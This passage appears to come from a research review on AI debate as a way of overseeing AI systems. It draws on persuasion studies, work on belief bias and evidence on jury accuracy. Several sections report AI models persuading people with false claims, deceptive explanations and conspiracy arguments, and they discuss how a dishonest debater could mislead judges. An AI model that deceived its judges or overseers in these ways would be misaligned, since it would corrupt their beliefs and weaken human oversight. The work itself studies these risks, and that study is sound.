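*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer series of experiments comparing AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shifted them by nearly 5 points more. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still shifted opinions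 by about 4 points less than the AI.

The AI systems had an obvious advantage in length and speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

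People were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the speaker had lied or made things up. Across the 13 groups of speakers in the main comparison, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility is the peripheral cue that Petty and colleagues suspected in Chaiken's experiment. Most of the effect wore off with time. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points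 to 1.9.

A word limit should restrain this kind of persuasion, and it gives both sides the same space. But refuting a claim usually takes more words than making one, so if one debater makes ten weak claims, the other may have room to answer only three. Irving and colleagues' rule that a single refuted claim should lose the debate would solve this problem if judges applied it.

### Truthful and deceptive persuasion

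Testing whether persuasion makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers, and political opinions are rarely right or wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader in a chat window argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The table shows how often quiz takers were right.

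| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

This setup is very close to consultancy, in which a single adviser has no opponent. On average, advice from a person made no difference to quiz takers' accuracy, and advice from the AI system made them slightly less accurate than answering alone. The drop was larger in a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, where people scored 75.3% alone and an average of 70.7% with advice. More persuasive advisers helped quiz takers when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

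People did become warier of the AI systems. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but lost about one point of this lead with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. Nothing similar happened with human persuaders. This kind of learning would be less useful in a debate between two copies of the same system, because general distrust of the system does not help the judge work out which copy is right.

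False explanations can be more persuasive than true ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated true and false news headlines on a five-point scale, then revised their ratings after seeing an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation defending the wrong verdict added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these changes.

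Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Part of this difference may be arithmetic. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to move when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, and far more when a deceptive one contradicts it. The explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers had selected the better ones. (The earlier version also used trivia questions, and at least one had the wrong answer. It counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the correct statement that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive.)

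Encouragingly, deceptive explanations for false headlines were about 0.35 points less persuasive when they did not logically support the verdict. People seem to have noticed irrelevant reasons even without an opponent to point them out. They would have had more trouble with a valid argument from a false premise, since checking its logic would not reveal the error.

The evidence is mixed on who is most vulnerable. Danry and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no better protected against deceptive explanations. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 602 people read deceptive AI arguments on social issues, and those who scored low on such a test were more vulnerable to some kinds of deception. People who knew or cared little about the topic were too, as the elaboration likelihood model would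 predict. When ten people thought aloud while reading, some distrusted particular details but accepted the overall story because it seemed plausible.

### From one speaker to two

In all of these experiments with AI systems, one speaker tried to persuade a listener and nobody argued the other side. A debater that shifts opinions by 13 points when unopposed may not shift them at all against an equally persuasive opponent. In a debate, the important question is whether the side with the right answer has an advantage.

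Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closest to measuring that advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued either for it or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. With a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the system argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly. Newer models with their normal safeguards gave these results:

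| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Averaged over the three models, the rise and the fall are almost identical, at about 20 points each. The model that lied least was the best at promoting conspiracy theories, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them.

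The truth had an advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when GPT-4o argued for a theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against. This was partly because GPT-4o sometimes refused to defend the theory, but even when it complied, its arguments for the theory raised belief less than they had without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A debate rule that penalises false statements would therefore help the honest side, but the other side could still mislead the judge in this way.

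A rebuttal that attacks the other side's specific claims can do more than return the judge to about where they started. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which the system corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level.

This suggests that people can give up a false belief soon after acquiring it, which a debate requires of its judges. But the researchers told participants that the AI system had misled them, and the system did not go on defending the theory. An honest debater would have neither advantage, because each side can accuse the other of misleading the judge, and the dishonest side can answer the correction.

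## Do prior beliefs outweigh the arguments?

People rate an argument higher when they already agree with its conclusion. On political topics, this agreement can affect their rating more than the argument's quality does. But people also tend to shift their views slightly in the direction of new information, even when they dislike it, as Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*. A judge of an AI debate who starts out doubting the right answer may therefore underrate the case for that answer and still become more inclined to accept it.

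### The death penalty experiment

The best-known demonstration is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One method compared murder rates in different states and the other followed them over time, and the researchers varied which method produced which result.

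The students first saw only a study's result and reported how it had changed their views. They then read about its methods, some criticisms and the replies, and rated how convincing they found the study from −8 to 8. The table shows these ratings.

| Study's result | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| The death penalty does not deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 |

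Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation. They also concluded that the mixed evidence had driven the two groups further apart, because by the end supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

When the students had seen only the results, both groups reported shifting their views toward what each study found. After reading the details and criticisms, opponents of the death penalty said the study showing deterrence had turned them further against it, by 0.9 points. This timing is worrying for AI debate because a debate also gives the judge criticisms of both sides, and a biased judge could use them to dismiss unwelcome arguments.

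However, the experiment had two weaknesses, which Guess and Coppock (2020) discuss in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, and people may not do this accurately. Several later researchers measured attitudes before and after instead, and according to Guess and Coppock none of them found that the groups had moved apart. (Individuals sometimes do become more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, calls this a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence.)

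The original experiment also had no control group. All the students read both studies, so nobody could tell how either one had affected their views. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results, including the self-reported polarization. They also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence on each side. The next table shows how much each additional study changed belief in deterrence, on a seven-point scale.

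| Study's result | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters | +0.30 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Does not deter | −0.18 | −0.36 | −0.50 |

Every group moved in the direction of the evidence, although the shifts of +0.16 and +0.11 could be due to chance. Liberals were initially more doubtful about deterrence than conservatives, and each side moved further when the evidence contradicted its usual view. Attitudes to the death penalty itself mostly changed less than beliefs about whether it deters murder. People judging an AI debate about a factual question have to form a factual belief, like the one about deterrence.

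### Belief bias in logic

Prior beliefs also affect how people judge logical arguments, even when the instructions are to consider only whether the conclusion follows. Take this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- All birds can fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Therefore, penguins can fly.

The argument is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. People tend to reject arguments like this because they know the conclusion is false. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "All birds lay eggs, and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds." The same reasoning would make crocodiles birds, because they lay eggs too. Psychologists call this belief bias.

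Belief bias is stronger for complex syllogisms than for simple ones. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people unconsciously replace the hard question of whether a conclusion follows with the easier question of whether it is believable. Judges of technical debates will often face the hard question, and they may rely more on what already seemed plausible as the reasoning gets more difficult.

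Doubting the penguin argument is sensible, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. But a judge who thinks the logic is faulty will look for the error in the wrong place, and may not give credit to a debater who correctly points to the first premise.

### Motivated reasoning

One explanation for these results is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. Taber and Lodge (2006) made this idea influential in political science with *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. In one of their experiments, students rated four arguments for gun control and four against. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer reading opposing arguments, and put more effort into attacking those than into supporting their own side's. Edwards and Smith (1996) had already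 reported the same uneven scrutiny in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*.

In Taber and Lodge's other experiment, students chose which arguments to read from labelled sources, such as the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. They mostly chose sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge reported that the students' attitudes then became more extreme, especially among those who had the strongest views or knew the most about politics. Coppock accepts that people rate and choose arguments in this biased way, but not that balanced evidence made them more extreme. The students had picked one-sided reading, so they may have moved in the direction of what they read. When David Redlawsk and colleagues later randomly varied how much unwelcome information people saw, small amounts had no clear effect and larger amounts moved people's views in the direction of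 the information. The judge of an AI debate reads both sides, so selective reading should be less of a problem there.

Dan Kahan and colleagues claimed that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, attributes the bias to people's ties to groups with shared values. Members care about agreeing with their group on issues like gun control or climate change, so they reason in ways that protect that agreement.

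Participants in Kahan's experiment had to interpret a small table of results that was easy to misread. An invented table shows the trick:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Cities that banned concealed handguns** | 200 | 100 |
| **Cities that did not** | 80 | 20 |

Crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 80% of those without one. The ban still looks successful because 200 is the largest number in the table. People who were good with numbers were more likely to read a table like this correctly when it was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

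This finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested it in a large, representative US sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, had 1,973 Americans judge news headlines and did not find that analytical people were more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics. Choosing numerate or analytical judges for AI debates therefore seems unlikely to backfire.

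### The Bayesian alternative

People can prefer evidence that fits their beliefs without wanting those beliefs to be true. Someone who reads that a new study found no link between smoking and cancer should suspect a mistake in the study, because so much other evidence shows a link.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments cannot separate the effect of motivation from the effect of prior beliefs. In one common design, researchers describe the same methods as leading to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In another, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs change more than people's motivation. An unwelcome conclusion, for example, usually also conflicts with what the reader believes to be true, and this conflict alone could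 lower the reader's rating.

Two people who care only about accuracy could produce the ratings that Lord and colleagues found. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters murder, and an opponent thinks the chance is 20%. Both believe that half of all studies are reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right 50% of the time.

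The supporter now reads a study that found no deterrence. Given the supporter's beliefs, a reliable study would find this with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The chance that the study is reliable is therefore 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. If the study had found deterrence, the same calculation would give about 60%.

The supporter should nevertheless become less sure about deterrence. Averaged over reliable and unreliable studies, a report of no deterrence has a probability of 0.3 if the death penalty deters and 0.7 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. The opponent's figures follow in the same way:

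| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence beforehand | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a study finding deterrence is reliable | 60% | 34% |
| Chance that a study finding none is reliable | 34% | 60% |
| Belief after reading only that deterrence was found | 90% | 37% |
| Belief after reading only that none was found | 63% | 10% |
| Belief after reading both | 80% | 20% |

Each reader thinks the study that contradicts their view is probably unreliable, but each study still moves both readers in the same direction. The effects of the two studies cancel out, so after reading both, the readers disagree as much as they did before.

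The supporter and the opponent would disagree more after reading both studies if they counted their prior beliefs twice. Suppose the supporter first uses the belief in deterrence to mark the study against it down to 34% and the study for it up to 60%, and then treats those ratings as independent facts about the studies when deciding what to believe. The supporter would end up about 87% sure of deterrence, and an opponent who made the same mistake would be only 13% sure. Low ratings for unwelcome evidence can be reasonable, but growing more confident after reading balanced evidence suggests an error of this kind.

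A judge can follow Bayes' rule and still be unreliable. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who think that only 5% of studies are high quality, and that a high-quality study would almost never find that climate change is real. By Bayes' rule, they should put the chance that a study is high quality at about 0.05% if it finds that climate change is real, and at 51% if it finds that climate change is a hoax. The calculation is correct, but the beliefs that go into it are badly wrong. Coppock also points out that Bayes' rule fits almost any pattern of ratings and belief change if researchers can assume whatever prior beliefs they like, so a good fit is weak evidence that people reason this way.

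How to reduce the bias depends on its cause. Paying judges for correct verdicts should help if they are favouring the answer they want. Several studies that Coppock cites found that payment made people more accurate about political facts, although so did giving them more time or just asking them to be accurate. Payment would do much less for a judge who sincerely holds a false belief, because that judge is already trying to be right.

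### Moving in parallel

When researchers randomly assign who receives information, people who disagree usually shift their views in the same direction. In one experiment that Coppock describes, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and others read nothing. The table shows how much the article raised support for the tax on a seven-point scale.

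| Participants | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans, ten days later | Democrats, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 people recruited online | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Coppock calls this "persuasion in parallel" and finds it across dozens of issues, with a typical shift of about five percentage points. "Parallel" applies only loosely here, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. But an article by a Republican did not make Democrats more hostile to the tax.

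Information backfires when it strengthens the belief it contradicts. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported some cases of this in 2010. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and, according to Coppock, found no backfire. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), ordinary people tried to persuade others who disagreed with them about politics. About 30% of the attempts succeeded. In about 11%, the listener moved the other way, but measurement error could account for all of these shifts.

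The main exceptions involve group loyalties. Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments, but not messages about which groups support a policy. Those messages can push opposing sides apart. Bonomi (2024) found that adding a statement about social policy to an economic message made people who disagreed with the social policy disagree with the economics too, but didn't make people who agreed with the social policy more likely to agree with the economics. A dishonest AI debater might therefore gain more by associating its opponent's answer with people the judge dislikes than by arguing against it.

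Other political scientists think Coppock's results leave room for motivated reasoning. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), Andrew Little argues that expecting motivated reasoning to cause backfire was a mistake, because bias could shrink the effect of evidence without reversing it. James Druckman adds that Coppock never measured or manipulated people's motives. Diana Mutz observes that if two groups always move in the same direction by the same amount, they will never agree.

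### Beliefs against argument quality

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) directly compared how much belief and argument quality affect people's ratings of arguments. Participants rated how true they found eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and then rated one argument about each. Good arguments gave strong evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. People rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as argument quality did.

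Participants who stated their beliefs first might have thought those beliefs were supposed to matter. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore had half of the participants rate the arguments first, which made no apparent difference. A third experiment included self-contradictory arguments. According to PsyPost, the left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

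The size of the gap depends on which arguments and which people the researchers compare. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which 152 people rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Ratings rose by 1.95 points from the strongest disagreement with a conclusion to the strongest agreement. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than self-contradictory ones, and 1.45 points higher than ones that mostly cited a famous supporter, such as President Biden on abortion. Belief therefore had 2.5 times the effect of quality in the first comparison and 1.3 times in the second.

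These figures also compare people with the two most extreme opinions. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed ratings by about 0.33 points, so two people who leaned slightly in opposite directions would differ by only 0.65 points, less than the effect of either flaw. In a later experiment by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, with 112 people, the same difference in belief corresponds to 0.4 points, compared with 0.68 for argument quality. For judges who lean only slightly, the quality of the argument may matter more than their beliefs.

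Neither experiment found that agreeing with a conclusion made people worse at telling good arguments from bad. People seem to have rated good and bad arguments higher by a similar amount when they agreed with the conclusion than when they disagreed, much as truth bias makes people more likely to believe both truths and lies. In a debate, this would favor the side the judge already agreed with, but the judge would still respond to better arguments.

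### From ratings to verdicts

The ratings and the experiments on belief change measure different things, so their results are compatible. A judge can call an argument weak, dislike the debater who made it, and still become more inclined to accept its conclusion. Low ratings for the honest debater therefore don't prove that a debate has failed.

But a shift in the right direction may not be enough to change the verdict. Suppose a judge thinks the right answer has only a 20% chance of being correct, and each round of debate, on balance, favours it as strongly as one study did in the death penalty example. The judge's confidence in it rises to 37% after one round and 58% after two. If the debate stops after one round, the judge's beliefs will be more accurate but the verdict will still be wrong. A judge who starts at 5% would need four rounds to reach the right verdict. Carro and colleagues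 recorded judges' confidence before and after a debate, which makes it possible to measure progress that doesn't change the verdict.

Strong prior beliefs can be the main influence on how people judge real debates. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) found that, in online debates, readers' prior beliefs were a better predictor of which debater would persuade them than the debaters' language was. The arguments may still have had an effect, because a reader whose view shifts only a little will usually side with the debater they agreed with at the start.

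Prior beliefs matter much less when judges have no opinion about the answer, as in Michael and colleagues' debates about unfamiliar science fiction stories. Success in those debates is therefore weak evidence that debate would work on contested subjects such as COVID-19, where judges may already hold firm, opposing views.

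## How well do juries decide between two opposing sides?

In about three quarters of criminal trials, the jury reaches the verdict the trial judge would have chosen. Estimates based on this agreement suggest juries are right at most 87–89% of the time, and less often when the evidence is close. The strength of the evidence affects their verdicts more than most irrelevant information does, but the order in which a side presents its evidence can also matter a lot.

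### How a trial resembles a debate

In an English or American jury trial, two advocates argue for opposite conclusions, and jurors without legal training decide who is right. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that the jurors are passive and learn the facts from two one-sided accounts. Neither advocate has a reason to bring up evidence that hurts their case, and jurors who want something clarified usually cannot ask. Cross-examination serves as the rebuttal, but Damaska warns that it can make reliable testimony look doubtful. Rules of evidence restrict what the advocates can present, much as word limits restrict the debaters in debate experiments.

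Trials also differ from AI debates. Jurors can see and hear the witnesses, and they discuss the case with each other before deciding. They should convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so they should acquit a defendant they think is 70% likely to be guilty. A debate judge should simply choose the answer that seems more likely to be right.

Jury accuracy is hard to measure, mainly because nobody knows the right verdict in most cases. *Jury Decision Making* notes that a DNA test or a later confession reveals it only rarely. Spencer (2006) explains in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that "right" can mean either that the jury applied the law correctly to the evidence it heard or that the verdict matches what really happened. A jury that acquits a guilty person for lack of proof is right in the first sense but wrong in the second. The second sense is the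 one that matters for AI debate.

### Agreement with trial judges

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel avoided this problem by asking trial judges what verdict they would have given in cases that a jury decided. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 trials and 555 trial judges. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reports the same comparison for 318 serious criminal trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Both studies counted half of the hung juries, which cannot agree on a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals.

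| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Total agreement** | **78%** | **75%** |

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries understood the evidence but wanted more proof before convicting. The newer data support this. In cases where the trial judge rated the evidence as medium in strength, juries acquitted 35 defendants the judge would have convicted and convicted only 10 the judge would have acquitted.

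Complexity did not explain the disagreements. Juries and trial judges agreed in 76% of the cases that the judges rated simple and 81% of those they rated moderately complex. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 cases that the judges rated highly complex, but 13 cases are too few to support a conclusion. Most criminal trials are probably much easier to follow than a debate about quantum computing.

Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that the difference may have more to do with which cases go to trial in each city than with the jurors.

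### From agreement to accuracy

Two people who are usually right will usually agree, so the rate of agreement gives a clue to accuracy. Suppose that juries and trial judges are equally accurate, with probability p of being right, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

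If agreement is 78%, this becomes 2p² − 2p + 1 = 0.78, and p is about 87%. The equation has a second solution, 13%, because two deciders who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree just as often. The agreement rate alone cannot rule out the second solution, though accuracy that low is hard to believe.

The assumption that the jury and the trial judge err independently is weak, because they hear the same witnesses, and a convincing but mistaken eyewitness could mislead both. Suppose this happens in 10% of trials, and that they err independently in the rest. To agree in 78% of all trials, they would have to agree in about 76% of the remaining ones, which requires each to be right in 86% of them. Each would then be right in only 77% of all trials.

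Excluding hung juries, juries and trial judges agreed in 80% of cases in Kalven and Zeisel's data and 77% in the newer data, which gives accuracies of 89% and 87% under these assumptions. Spencer argues that these estimates are probably too high, as they would be if juries and trial judges tend to make the same mistakes or if trial judges are more accurate than juries. For example, if shared influences raise agreement by 11.5 percentage points, the estimated accuracy of juries falls to 80% in the older trials and 78% in the newer ones.

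These levels of agreement are also less impressive than they sound, because juries and judges would often agree by chance. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, juries convicted 68% of defendants and trial judges would have convicted 84%. If both had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

Spencer also fitted a fuller statistical model to the newer data, using ratings of the strength of the evidence from both the jury and the trial judge. It puts the accuracy of juries at 83–85% and that of trial judges at 87–88%. One version of the model gives these estimates for every 100 defendants:

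| | Jury convicts | Jury acquits |
|---|---|---|
| **72 guilty** | 62 | 10 |
| **28 not guilty** | 7 | 21 |

About one conviction in ten is therefore wrong. Convicting every defendant would be right 72% of the time, so the juries' 83% is only 11 points better. But if juries kept the same error rates and only half the defendants were guilty, they would still be right about 80% of the time.

We can also calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity used for lie detection, from these estimates. The jury convicts 86% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent, so d′ is about 1.75, compared with Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 for people judging whether a stranger is lying. Jurors have documents, physical evidence and several witnesses to compare, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they are much better at spotting liars.

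All of these figures are uncertain. The 25% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, the four courts were not a random sample, and the model does not account for strong but misleading evidence that fools both the jury and the trial judge.

### Clear and close cases

The averages of 83% and 87% combine clear cases with close ones, in which judges and juries agreed much less often. Spencer cites an analysis by Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair of some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials. The jury agreed with the trial judge in 614 of 675 cases (91%) when the judge considered the evidence clear, and in 307 of 516 (59%) when the judge considered the case close.

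By the simple formula above, these rates correspond to accuracies of 95% in clear cases and 72% in close ones. The 72% may be too high because the jury and the trial judge can make the same mistakes. It may also be too low as a measure of how well juries understand evidence, since in a close case a stricter standard of proof can produce a different verdict even when both see the evidence the same way. The figure for close cases is probably more relevant to AI debate, since developers have little need for a debate when the answer is obvious.

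Stronger evidence clearly makes juries more likely to convict. Jurors who have just convicted someone may rate the evidence as strong to justify their decision, so it is safer to use the ratings that trial judges gave before they heard the verdict. The data from Eisenberg and colleagues give these conviction rates:

| Trial judge's rating of the evidence | Trial judge would convict | Jury convicted |
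|---|---|---|
| Weak (26 cases) | 27% | 46% |
| Medium (149 cases) | 78% | 61% |
| Strong (113 cases) | 99% | 87% |

In Eisenberg and colleagues' statistical models, the strength of the evidence strongly predicted the verdict, no matter who rated the evidence. The racial make-up of the jury had no consistent effect. They also cite earlier studies in which the strength of the evidence mattered so much that other influences were hard to detect.

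Experiments find that information jurors should ignore can affect their judgments. In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 tests of pretrial publicity, with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were more likely to judge the defendant guilty, with an average correlation of 0.16. This is roughly the difference between conviction rates of 58% and 42%. In the table, conviction rates for weak and strong evidence differ by 41 points, but those rates come from real trials, so the comparison with experiments is only rough.

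The effect of a defendant's race is less predictable. *The Verdicts Are In* (Lewis, 2021) summarises an experiment by Emily Shaw and colleagues in which 822 people watched a drug-trafficking trial and deliberated in 144 mock juries. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants were less likely to convict a Black defendant than a white one. Before deliberation, the odds of a guilty verdict were about 1.5 times as high for the white defendant.

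Irrelevant considerations probably matter most in close cases. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their own values. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines this idea. Jurors may also form a preference early and interpret later evidence to suit it. *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, in Scientific American, describes experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo that found this bias in people judging mock trials. A debate judge who starts to favour one side after the opening statements could make the same mistake, even with no prior opinion about the question.

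### The story model

Jurors hear evidence in pieces, often out of order, and a piece may mean little until another witness explains it. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, proposed that jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story about what happened, including what caused each event and what people intended. In their model, jurors then compare the story with the possible verdicts and choose the one that fits best.

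Jurors can accept the same testimony but fill in the gaps differently. If a man stabs someone in a fight, one juror may infer that he went home to fetch a knife because he wanted revenge, which fits murder. Another may infer that he always carried a knife and panicked when the other man attacked him, which fits self-defence. When Pennington and Hastie interviewed people from jury pools who had watched a murder trial on film, they found that those who chose different verdicts had constructed different stories.

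In 1988 they tested whether making a story easier to build would change the verdict. According to Get Revising's *Reaching a verdict persuading a jury*, 130 students listened to recorded evidence from a mock trial, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the events, or in witness order, which grouped the evidence by witness as a real trial does. The content was the same, but the share of guilty verdicts varied widely:

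| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The 47-point gap between 78% and 31% is much larger than the typical effect of pretrial publicity. But when both sides used the same order, the rates were close, at 59% and 63%. So two equally skilled AI debaters might cancel out each other's advantage in storytelling if the true answer is as easy to turn into a story as the false one. But a false account can be simple and satisfying when the truth involves coincidence or several unrelated causes.

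In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie found that how easily people could build a story affected both their verdicts and the weight they gave to evidence about a witness's credibility, although they remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. The story model fitted people who gave one judgement at the end, but not those who gave a new judgement after each block of evidence. A debate judge who reports a probability after every round may therefore reason differently from one who waits until the end.

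### Two advocates or one investigator?

In many European countries, the trial judge does most of the questioning and tries to reconstruct the whole story. Lawyers call this inquisitorial procedure, as opposed to the adversarial procedure of English and American courts. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared simplified versions of the two in a series of experiments. Their results are better evidence about bias and perceived fairness than about accuracy, though they are often quoted in favour of adversarial procedure.

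Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 law students play lawyers in an assault case. The students used points to get facts and then chose which ones to pass on to the court. Some were partisans, who would earn more if their client won, while others were neutral and were told to help the court reach a fair and accurate decision. The table shows how the evidence changed on its way to the court.

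| Facts favouring side A, as discovered | Presented by two neutral lawyers | Presented by two partisans | Presented by a partisan for A and a neutral lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 36% | about 33% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 60% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 64% | about 88% |

Partisans reported almost nothing that hurt their own client. Those with the weaker case also searched harder. When facing another partisan, they bought 27.5 facts on average, compared with 17 for partisans with the stronger case. As a result, two partisans made a one-sided case look closer than it was. Every arrangement produced about 18 to 20 different facts, so having two partisans did not give the court more information overall.

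Lind and colleagues point out that this distortion could be useful if the first facts to emerge favour the wrong side. The evidence still favoured the stronger side after two partisans had selected it, so a judge of an AI debate would be less confident than the full evidence justified but could still choose correctly. When only one lawyer was a partisan, an evenly balanced case came to favour that lawyer's client, which illustrates the danger of consultancy.

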